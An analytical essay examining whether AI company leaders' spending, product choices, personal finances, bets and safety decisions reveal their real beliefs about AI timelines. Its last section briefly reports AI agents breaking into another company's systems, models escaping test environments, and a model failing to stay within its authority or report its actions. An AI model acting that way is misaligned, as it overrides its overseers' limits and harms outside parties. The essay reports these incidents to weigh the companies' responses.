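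Competition also affects pay. Suppose a researcher is worth $2 billion to Meta and $240 million to the next-highest bidder. Meta can hire him for about $250 million, and it would pay the same if he were worth only $260 million to it. The salary therefore shows only the minimum that Meta's leaders think he is worth, and that minimum depends mostly on what other companies would pay. Competition between clubs also drives up top footballers' pay, so a very high salary doesn't by itself show that an employer expects its industry to transform the economy.

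Meta had reasons to bid high that did not depend on timelines. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed developers that spring, and very few people had experience training the largest models. Its enormous advertising business could fund the offers. A rival might also lose months of work when one of these people left, which made the hire worth more to Meta than the person's research alone.

Competition explains Meta's haste less well. A leader who thought the important work would take 15 years could have trained more researchers and waited for pay to fall. Zuckerberg was unwilling to wait, and in July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence was in sight. He controls a majority of Meta's votes, so the decision is better evidence of his own beliefs than a similar decision would be of most chief executives' beliefs. It suggests he thought the next few years would matter a great deal, though perhaps only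 for Meta's position in the industry.

Meta could not be sure its researchers would stay for four years. By June 2026, OpenAI had hired a prominent researcher from a senior position in Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to Haranas. An employer that expects rivals to poach its staff has to count mainly on their first year or two of work, whatever it thinks about AI.

### Why would a company close to superintelligence sell advertisements?

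People who argue from product choices have mostly pointed to OpenAI. In May 2025 it agreed to buy io, a start-up founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion, in order to make consumer devices. In September it let American ChatGPT users buy goods within the chat. A day later it launched Sora, an app for scrolling through short AI-generated videos. In January 2026 it announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, although in 2024 Altman had called advertising a last resort.

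Critics saw these as the plans of an ordinary internet company. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argued in October 2025 that a company that still expected its technology to run much of the economy soon would not try to make quick money from ads alongside fake videos. The reasoning is that engineers and chips used for videos can't be used to build superintelligence, which would be worth far more.

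Altman replied on X that OpenAI needed capital and that almost all of its research effort still went into AGI. He added that it was good to show people enjoyable new products along the way and perhaps earn some money from them. Products can also keep users away from competitors and supply training data, though these benefits vary by product.

| Product | Does it pay for compute? | Does it keep users? | Does it supply useful data? |
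|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising in ChatGPT | Yes, from people who do not subscribe | No, and it may annoy some | A little |
| Shopping in ChatGPT | Yes, if people buy enough | Yes | Some, on how agents handle purchases |
| Sora app | Not at first, since video is expensive to generate | Perhaps | Some, on video and what people like |
| Consumer devices | Not for years | Yes, if they sell | Perhaps a great deal, much later |

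Advertising fits the reply best. According to a *Financial Times* report cited by Peterson, OpenAI projected that from 2026 to 2030 it would spend $278 billion more than it took in, an average of about $56 billion a year. If advertisements earned $1 a month from each of 800 million non-paying users, they would bring in $9.6 billion a year before costs, about a sixth of the average annual shortfall. A leader who believed that superintelligence was three years away and would take a lot of compute would want this money badly, but a leader who expected only a successful chatbot would want it too.

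The reply works less well for devices. A company that buys a hardware start-up in 2025 will probably wait at least two years to sell its first product and several more to earn its money back. OpenAI also paid for io mostly in its own shares. Its valuation rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to $852 billion a year later, so the shares it gave up probably more than doubled in value. A leader confident of superintelligence should have been reluctant to part with them. But the purchase cost only about 2 per cent of the company. Apple and Google control the phones on which people use ChatGPT, so Altman might have bought io as insurance in case superintelligence took longer than he hoped.

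### Launching Sora and then closing it

Sora is the hardest product to defend on these grounds, because it used a lot of scarce compute and brought in little money. It might have helped OpenAI learn to build models that simulate the physical world, but researchers can work on that without running a social network.

Suppose that 30 per cent of leaders who believe in short timelines would launch such an app in OpenAI's position, compared with 50 per cent of other leaders. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6. An observer who initially put the probability that Altman believes his stated timeline at 40 per cent should lower it to about 29 per cent, a larger change than the one the training programme justified in Amodei's case.

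OpenAI changed course soon afterwards. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" and paused projects outside the company's core business to improve ChatGPT (The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*). Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, urged staff to abandon "side quests". She told them to concentrate on OpenAI's coding model, on making ChatGPT a tool for work, and on winning more customers, according to The News International's *From AI layoffs to hiring frenzy*. In March 2026 the company announced it was closing the Sora app, and it also scaled back its shopping feature.

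If the launch counts as evidence against Altman having short timelines, the closure should count as evidence for it. If 90 per cent of leaders with short timelines would have closed the app within six months, and 70 per cent of other leaders would have, the probability that he has short timelines rises from 29 to about 34 per cent. The increase is small because ordinary business reasons were enough to close the app. While OpenAI was occupied with image and video models, Anthropic "quietly carved out a bigger share of the enterprise space", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*, and a leader would have wanted those customers back even with no view about superintelligence.

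Sora may therefore reflect OpenAI's management more than Altman's timeline. A company with hundreds of millions of users and several ambitious executives will start some projects that do not fit its strategy. If Altman had insisted on keeping the app while researchers were short of chips, that would have been much stronger evidence that he did not expect their work to succeed soon.

### Patel's argument from office skills

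Patel argues instead from how AI companies train their models. They pay outside firms to build *reinforcement learning environments*, which are practice versions of tasks such as browsing the web or building a financial model in Excel. The model attempts the task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Companies also pay physicians and people with doctorates to write questions and ideal answers in their fields.

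Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that there is no point in teaching models Excel in advance if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they will not. He concludes that the companies' actions "hint at a world view" in which models will continue to be poor at learning from experience. He argues that human workers are valuable because employers do not have to build a special training programme for each small part of a job. His example is a biologist who looks at slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and her next task would need another training programme.

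One reply Patel considers is that companies need only enough of this training to build an AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn like people. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that scientists have worked on for decades without success. An AI researcher also does not need to make a consultant's slides, so this plan does not explain why companies teach models that skill.

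The other reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having millions of copies of a model learn it separately for each customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but he thinks it is wrong for most jobs because so much of what workers know is specific to their company.

Amodei gave a third reply when Patel asked him the question in February 2026. He said Anthropic aims to train on enough different tasks for the model to *generalise*, or handle tasks it has never practised, rather than to teach it every skill. He compared this with early language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and handled other kinds of text poorly, but GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the internet, began to do things nobody had trained it for. When Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, roughly as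 if it had fitted a line to the data.

He also rejected the assumption behind the dilemma, arguing that models may not need to learn on the job as people do because they already know far more than any person and can take in up to a million words of new material while working on a task. He thinks this may be enough for a country of geniuses and is confident it is enough for trillions of dollars in revenue. He also sees a good chance that companies will solve on-the-job learning in a year or two. Someone who believes this has no reason to stop buying practice tasks, even if Patel is right that the approach will fail.

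Teaching AI models specific skills can be worthwhile even if better learners are coming soon. If an Excel training environment costs $1 million and brings in $3 million of extra business in a year, a company should buy it even if next year's models will make it useless. Patel's argument is therefore stronger against a leader who expects human-like learning within months than against one who expects it in three years.

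The choice of tasks would reveal more than the amount spent on them. A company that mainly wants its models to generalise should pay for a variety of tasks, including some with no commercial value, while one that mainly wants to sell the skills themselves should concentrate on the software that large customers already use. Patel's examples of spreadsheets and slides fit the aim of selling skills better, but they are also the tasks an outsider would be most likely to hear about. Amodei also told Patel that he could speak only for Anthropic.

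## What do leaders and staff do with their own money and careers?

Personal choices should be better evidence of belief than corporate spending, because an AI researcher who stops saving for retirement, or resigns just before her shares vest, bears the financial cost herself, while a chief executive who orders chips mostly spends shareholders' money. A few personal choices are better evidence, but the best-documented ones, selling shares and promising to give them away, fit short and long timelines about equally well.

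Leaders' and employees' financial choices are hard to interpret as evidence of what they believe about AI, partly because people manage their money for many reasons. Someone whose whole fortune is in one company would be wise to sell some of her shares whatever she thought about AI. She may wait to sell because of taxes, or sell now to buy a house for a growing family. The choices of very rich people are even harder to interpret, because a founder with $20 billion can prepare for both transformative AI in 2028 and a normal old age.

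### How short timelines change saving

If a researcher sees a 50 per cent chance that AI will make savings pointless within five years, by making everything cheap or by killing everyone, she should discount the future by about 14 percentage points a year more than someone who expects neither outcome. This assumes the chance is the same every year, which makes it about 13 per cent a year, or (ln 2)/5 = 0.139 in the continuous form economists usually use for discount rates.

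If she invests $10,000 for 30 years at 5 per cent above inflation, it grows to about $43,000. But the chance that money still matters halves every five years, so after 30 years it is 1 in 64, and the expected useful value of her investment is only about $680. Over one year that chance falls by just 13 per cent, so she should still keep an emergency fund.

A colleague might also say "50 per cent within five years" but think that if nothing has happened by then, current methods have failed and nothing will happen for decades. For him the same $10,000 has an expected useful value of about $21,600, so he should keep paying into his pension. An observer would be wrong to conclude from those payments that he doesn't believe his own forecast.

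AI might also destroy wages while leaving money useful. In that case, capital would become more valuable and people should save more. For example, a woman might earn $200,000 in each of two periods, get no interest on savings, and value every doubling of her spending equally.

| What she expects before the second period | What she should do in the first |
|---|---|
| No change | Save nothing |
| A 50% chance that money loses its purpose | Borrow $67,000 |
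| A 50% chance that wages vanish but money keeps its value | Save $78,000 |

She gives transformative AI the same probability in the last two rows. Caleb Maresca's 2025 paper *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* gives another reason to save, because a household's wealth when AI arrives may determine how much AI labour it controls afterwards. Someone's savings are therefore weak evidence of her timeline unless she also explains what she thinks money will be for. The same ambiguity applies to saving and interest rates across a whole economy.

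### What AI researchers say about retirement

A few people in the field have linked their expectations about AI to retirement saving. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he does not put money into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told the magazine that he expects everything to be automated by the time he could use retirement savings, if people are still here. In January 2026 Musk advised podcast listeners not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years because "it won't matter".

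Soares's remark is the most informative of the three because he describes something he does and gives his reason. But it is evidence only that he expects danger within his working life, not that he expects it by 2028, since someone who thought catastrophe very likely by 2050 could make the same choice. Musk risks nothing by giving his advice, because he will never need a pension.

Short timelines do not always give people a reason to skip a pension. Many American employers match employees' contributions dollar for dollar, up to a limit. An employee who leaves after a year can often withdraw both contributions, pay income tax and a 10 per cent penalty, and still have much more than if they had not contributed.

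No published survey appears to have measured how much AI researchers save, or whether those with shorter timelines save less. The nearest evidence is a 1993 study of Americans by Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod, which found that people who thought nuclear war less likely tended to save more. So fear of a catastrophe can affect ordinary people's saving, but a handful of interviews cannot show how common this is among people who build AI.

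### Share sales at OpenAI and Anthropic

Far more is public about how employees sell their shares. Staff at a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale, which companies do to keep talented people who would otherwise wait years for their money (Fortune 2025). In late 2024, OpenAI let each current employee sell up to $10 million of stock (Fortune 2024). By October 2025 the limit was $30 million, and about 75 of the more than 600 sellers reportedly sold the maximum (Smalera 2026, *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*). In August 2026, OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares (Mint, *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*).

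Anthropic started smaller, offering in 2025 to buy up to 20 per cent of each person's shares, with a limit of $2 million (The Decoder, *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). In the next sale, in April 2026, its staff sold fewer shares than investors had expected (SightsIn Plus, *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares*, 2026). When the company went public in November, its seven founders each sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million (Novaknown, *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened*, 2026).

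| When | Sellers | Total | Price or valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | OpenAI staff | About $1.6 billion | $210 a share ($157 billion) |
| By August 2025 | OpenAI staff | $1 billion | $300 billion |
| 2025 | Anthropic staff | Several hundred million dollars (planned) | $61.5 billion |
| October 2025 | OpenAI staff | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| April 2026 | Anthropic staff | Less than investors expected | $350 billion |
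| August 2026 | OpenAI staff | About $7 billion | $852 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's founders | $1.96 billion | $83 a share (about $1.5 trillion) |

People who sell their shares in AI companies may still believe in short timelines. A researcher who expects money to lose its purpose in 2028 has reason to sell and spend the proceeds before then, and one who fears AI might sell to fund safety work. Nearly everyone at these companies also has an ordinary reason to sell, because their salary, savings and next job all depend on the same industry.

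Holding shares is just as ambiguous. SightsIn Plus took the low turnout at Anthropic in April as a sign of optimism about the company, which is probably right. But by the end of May, Anthropic (2026) had announced a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, so expecting a better price by the summer would have been reason enough for employees to keep their shares. Tax is another reason to hold. A wealthy Californian can owe more than a third of her gain in tax if she sells her shares, but nothing if she gives them to charity. Malmendier and Tate could infer optimism from executives' decisions to keep their stock options only because those executives were free to cash in.

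The Anthropic founders' share sale is almost no evidence about their timelines. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares, which would have raised $250 million at $74, the midpoint of the first price range, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The number therefore appears to come from a target in dollars. Each founder kept between 239 million and 242 million shares, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, so each sold only about 1.4 per cent of their stake. A founder would want a quarter of a billion dollars in something safer whether they expected transformative AI next year or just a good software business.

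Altman told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, so outsiders don't have even this weak evidence about him.

### Resignations that put shares at risk

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. At the time, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to cancel the shares of those who refused, even shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. He expected to lose about $1.7 million, roughly 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

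After *Vox* reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI announced that it would not take back anyone's earned shares, and Kokotajlo kept his. His refusal is still good evidence, because he thought he would lose the money when he refused.

His sacrifice mainly shows what he thought of OpenAI. He could have resigned and kept the shares by signing, so the $1.7 million was the price of being free to speak. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. This also implies some belief about timing, since OpenAI's habits in 2024 would hardly matter if AGI were 40 years away. In June 2024 he told *The New York Times* that he saw a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2027, but someone who expected it in 2035 could have made the same choice.

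Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had been there four months, and his first shares would have vested after six, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI.

Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that neither of his employers was acting responsibly. In later interviews he said his colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He also said current models are not clever enough to cause extinction.

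Coxon's haste is relevant to how near he thinks the danger is. Waiting two more months for the shares would use up 8 per cent of the decisive period for someone who thinks it will last two years, but less than 1 per cent for someone who thinks there are 20 years left. Most people who thought they had 20 years would have waited. He may also have found the work intolerable, or realised that people would trust a critic more if he left with nothing. Overall, his resignation is strong evidence that he thinks the danger is real and fairly good evidence that he thinks it is near.

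Both sacrifices were probably smaller than they look. To someone who believes there is an even chance that money will soon be useless, shares are worth only about half as much, so giving them up is a smaller loss. Such sacrifices can distinguish believers in short timelines from everyone else partly because believers expect to lose less by making them.

Coxon's account of his former bosses may matter more here than his own beliefs. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If so, they understate their fears in public, rather than exaggerating them as the marketing theory holds. But Coxon named nobody, and private fear doesn't show when these people expect transformative AI to arrive. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about what staff believe, and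 put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Someone could hold that view and still expect nothing drastic before 2033.

### A bet that pays before the end of the world

Bets should reveal beliefs more precisely than resignations do, because the odds are explicit. But nobody can collect on a correct prediction of human extinction. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, solved this by having Caplan, the optimist, pay Yudkowsky $100 up front. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

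For Yudkowsky, the bet is a 13-year loan at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation, which he expects not to repay if he is right. If he could otherwise borrow at a rate r, the bet is worthwhile when the chance of doom by 2030 exceeds 1 − ½(1 + r)^13.

| Other borrowing rate, above inflation | Chance of doom that justifies the bet |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% or more | None needed |

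Someone with credit card debt could therefore accept these terms without believing in doom. The stake is also tiny, and Yudkowsky said, half-jokingly, that he wanted to put Caplan's long record of winning bets on the side of human survival.

Larger bets of this kind would lose most of their attraction for the borrower, because a lender who handed over $10 million would want security, such as a claim on her house or savings. She would then have to preserve assets that she expected to become worthless.

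AI leaders have mostly avoided public bets. In 2024, after Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that the prediction was wrong. Musk did not accept, but this is only weak evidence that he doubted his own date, because $1 million means little to him and losing in public would have been embarrassing.

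### Should pessimists bet against the market?

The economist Tyler Cowen has pressed people who expect AI to destroy humanity to say whether they are *short the market*, meaning they have placed bets that pay off if share prices fall. He argues that if they know something investors don't, they should be able to profit from it, and that their failure to do so suggests they don't fully believe what they say.

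Pessimists reply that the money would come too late. A pessimist might think AI has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone by 2030, but that investors would panic early enough for her to spend her winnings in only one in ten of those futures. Her bet on doom would then pay off 3 per cent of the time. In most other futures she would lose money, perhaps a lot, because AI companies could become hugely profitable before anything went wrong. Borrowing and spending, as in Yudkowsky's bet, or even buying AI shares would make more sense for her.

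Cowen has a fair answer to part of this. If AI becomes more dangerous year by year, evidence should accumulate and prices should fall while money is still useful, so one in ten may be too low. A pessimist who profited early could also spend the money on preventing the disaster. But his challenge is strongest against someone who expects a slow and visible decline. Many pessimists expect a boom followed by a sudden end, and their beliefs imply that they should not short the market.

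### Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner has bet on an AI boom. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputes. That year he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting very rapid progress in AI, and started a hedge fund of the same name with about $225 million. The fund gained 193 per cent in 2025 and 439 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*, a German investment article.

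In July 2026 AI shares fell and the fund lost about two-thirds of its value. It had borrowed heavily, so when its banks demanded more collateral it had to sell nearly all its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* points out that the building boom Aschenbrenner predicted was happening, and that some of the shares recovered just after he sold. The German article puts the fund's position at about four dollars of shares for every dollar of capital. At that ratio, a 25 per cent fall wipes out an investor's capital even if the investor is completely right about 2028. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold* gives a lower figure, $1.60 in shares plus $1 in bets on falling prices. Amodei made a similar point about compute, saying that being a year early could bankrupt Anthropic.

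The fund's latest disclosure, filed on 16 November, covers its holdings on 30 September. Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* lists them.

| Holding | What the company or fund does | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| SharonAI shares | Rents out AI computing | 440.7 |
| CleanSpark, IREN and Bitdeer shares | Bitcoin mining and data centres | 80.8 |
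| Fermi shares | Power and sites for data centres | 11.3 |
| Bloom Energy call options | Fuel cells | 389.2 |
| Nebius call options | Rents out AI computing | 332.6 |
| SanDisk call options | Data storage | 182.7 |
| Roundhill Memory ETF call options | Holds shares in memory-chip makers | 140.3 |

A call option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. The table gives the value of the shares the options cover, and the fund will have paid much less for the options themselves. Every holding lost value after 30 September, according to NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24*, and SharonAI fell 58 per cent in October alone. Nobody outside the fund knows whether it sold before prices fell.

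These holdings would pay off if companies kept building data centres, with or without AGI. Aschenbrenner expects much more of Anthropic. He called its shares "shockingly cheap", and his fund's model puts the company's revenue run rate at the end of 2027 at $420 billion under tight constraints and $1.2 trillion under looser ones, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter*. Analysts expect revenue of about $130 billion for the whole of 2027. Anthropic was the fund's largest unlisted investment until it went public, according to am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*, and that stake fits his forecasts better than shares in a bitcoin miner do.

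In his November letter to investors, he predicts that Claude will automate 95 per cent of Anthropic's research by November 2027, and that "a civilization of alien geniuses" will arrive by 2028 unless governments ban it. The letter is also a sales document, since he wants his clients to stay. Hedge fund managers usually keep a share of their clients' gains without sharing the losses, so they risk less on a daring bet than it seems. Still, he nearly lost everything on this view in July and was buying similar shares again by September. If he were only selling a story, the July losses would have given him an easy opportunity to change it. He probably believes his timeline, but he left OpenAI in 2024, so his bets are poor evidence of what its current leaders think.

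### Promises to give the money away

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The prospectus describes these pledges as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg have all signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. None of these promises has a deadline soon enough to test what these leaders believe about 2028.

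How fast the founders give would be more revealing. If a donor sees a 50 per cent chance that her gifts will lose their purpose within five years, waiting a year reduces their expected value by 13 per cent, so she should give soon. But a donor who expects her shares to rise tenfold, and thinks charities will still need money afterwards, should wait.

Many Anthropic employees have had little chance to give so far because they cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL, although the US Treasury secretary has said that at least one founder will soon donate to a savings programme for children. Employees also have a reason to pledge shares to charity that is unrelated to timelines. According to thezvi, Anthropic gives them extra votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they pledge.

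Some early investors have given money away faster. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving, the funder they created, raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it wants to spend faster. Donors would also spend faster if they simply expected much more money to reach the same causes soon.

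Which causes the founders give to may eventually be a better clue to their beliefs than how fast they give. If Amodei believes his forecast that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, he should prefer mosquito nets, which save lives next year, to a medical research institute that will publish its best work in the 2040s.

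## Do safety spending and decisions to slow down match the stated timelines?

A leader who expects very capable and dangerous AI within a few years should be preparing for it now. Critics conclude that AI leaders don't expect it that soon, because their companies seem to spend little on safety and release new models quickly. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a small share of its research compute goes to safety, and both Anthropic and OpenAI gave up weeks of training by pausing it. Most of the pauses followed accidents, so they are better evidence of how dangerous leaders think today's systems are than of when leaders expect transformative AI.

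### Timing and danger are separate beliefs

The critics' argument combines a belief about when powerful AI will arrive with a belief about how dangerous it will be. A leader who expects it in two years but thinks it will almost certainly be safe has little reason to spend heavily on safety today, as does one who thinks it extremely dangerous but expects it in thirty. In this invented example, the last column multiplies the chance that powerful AI arrives soon by the chance that it is dangerous.

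| Leader | Chance of powerful AI within three years | Chance that it then causes a catastrophe, without preparation | Chance of a catastrophe within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| B | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| C | 80% | 40% | 32% |

A and B would probably spend about the same on safety, although A has much shorter timelines. Low spending is therefore evidence only that a leader is not like C.

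In public, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI sound like C. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Altman said in September that even a 10 per cent risk of human extinction by the end of the decade was "unacceptable". Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", which makes it more important for developers to prepare.

A leader who expects powerful AI soon has reason to prepare only if they also think preparation would work. Amodei wrote in September that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Someone who held that view could have expected powerful AI soon and still spent little on safety. But Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless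 gold mine of insight", so he can no longer give this reason for not slowing down.

### How much research compute goes to safety

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, gives the only recent measurement of safety spending. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research. The share was 12 per cent for research that AI itself carried out, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The week ran from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), so the figures predate OpenAI's disclosure the next day that its agents had broken into another company's systems, as well as the alarms later that summer.

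Anthropic measured safety's share of research compute, not of all its compute. If half of its chips served customers, as in the hypothetical company Amodei described to Patel, safety research would take about 3 per cent of the total. On the other hand, when work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. It also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. For example, a researcher who reads a model's answers for signs of deception draws a salary but uses few chips. Spending in dollars would be a better measure, but Anthropic gave no figure for it in the draft prospectus that Hindustan Times describes.

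Doubling safety's share of Anthropic's research compute from 6 to 12 per cent would have delayed growth in the compute for its other research by about three weeks, if the company's compute was growing as fast as Amodei expects the industry's to, roughly threefold a year. The share for other research would have fallen from 94 to 88 per cent, and compute that triples every year makes up that difference in ln(94/88)/ln 3 = 0.06 years.

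A leader who thought that extra compute for safety research would make powerful AI noticeably safer should have accepted a three-week delay. Perhaps Anthropic's safety researchers could not have used more chips well, or perhaps its leaders were unwilling to lose three weeks to a competitor. Neither explanation requires the leaders to believe in long timelines, and a leader who expected the decisive models next year would worry more about losing three weeks than one who expected them in 2045.

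Other large AI companies do not appear to publish an equivalent share, but OpenAI once promised one. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured so far. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never got close to that amount and OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. By then both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it.

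The promise was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's compute tripled each year, the compute it had secured by July 2023 would be 1/27 of its total three years later, and the promised fifth of that would be less than 1 per cent of the total. I think the broken promise is stronger evidence than Anthropic's 6 per cent, because OpenAI itself had decided how much compute the problem needed. It suggests that OpenAI's leaders did not treat the problem as urgent in 2023 and 2024. They might have doubted their stated timeline or the danger, or wanted the chips for ChatGPT.

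### What the companies stopped in 2026

| When | Act | Known cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic holds Mythos back from general release | Much of a lead of several months, in Amodei's account | The finished model was too good at cyberattacks |
| August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and holds back its largest planned training run | Two weeks of that training | Its agents had attacked another company |
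| August | Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments | Several weeks of that training | Its own models had broken out of tests |
| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models and abandons one of them | A "real competitive cost" | An agent had escaped from a test environment |
| September | OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales; no figure | The model did not reliably stay within its authority |
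| November | Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model until January | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment; no incident |

OpenAI's August pause gave it time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. Greg Brockman, its president, later said that it had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI described its September pause as a "real competitive cost," according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic described its own August pause in a post on alignment and security at the end of that month.

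These acts were expensive, but the companies were mostly responding to faults they had already found. A leader who expected AGI in 2045 would also stop a training run whose agents were breaking into other people's computers, because another break-in could lead to lawsuits and new laws. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users what it had done. An ordinary software company might delay a product for the same reasons.

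The pauses may also have been a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than they seem. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because its newest model was using so much capacity. A company short of chips can use some of the chips freed by a pause in training to serve customers.

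One of OpenAI's newer practices is better evidence of what it expects in the future. Altman said in September that the company now writes a *safety case*, an argument that a plan is safe enough to carry out, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to improve a model significantly. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he thinks older safety policies concentrated too much on finished models. OpenAI has no reason to write these safety cases unless it thinks a single run could produce something dangerous. But Altman could believe that about the next few months without expecting transformative AI by 2030.

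### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay in November is the best evidence in the table, because Amodei said no incident had caused it. He wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, mainly from the teams that train and run its models (Mynavi News, 2026, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*). That is roughly 3 per cent of the company's staff.

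Amodei's decision to wait for better protection against theft suggests that he expects the model Anthropic starts training in January to be considerably more dangerous than its current ones. If he thought the next generation would be only slightly better, he would have had little reason to wait. The delay does not show that he expects a "country of geniuses".

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* replies that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, so nobody can check the delay. It also notes that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay. In its October prospectus, the company wrote that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The prospectus makes me more confident that the delay is real, since a false statement in it would have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits.

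The delay was still a limited sacrifice. Smaller experiments continued, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning Amodei announced the delay, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

### Calls to slow down and what followed

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, and under its new policy it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to *Semafor*. Critics can reasonably say that Anthropic gave up a safety commitment just when it was about to matter. But the decision also counts against the view that Amodei secretly has long timelines. If dangerous models were ten years away, the promise would not have constrained Anthropic for years, and keeping it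 would have been good publicity. Dropping it makes more sense if Amodei expected to have to honour it soon.

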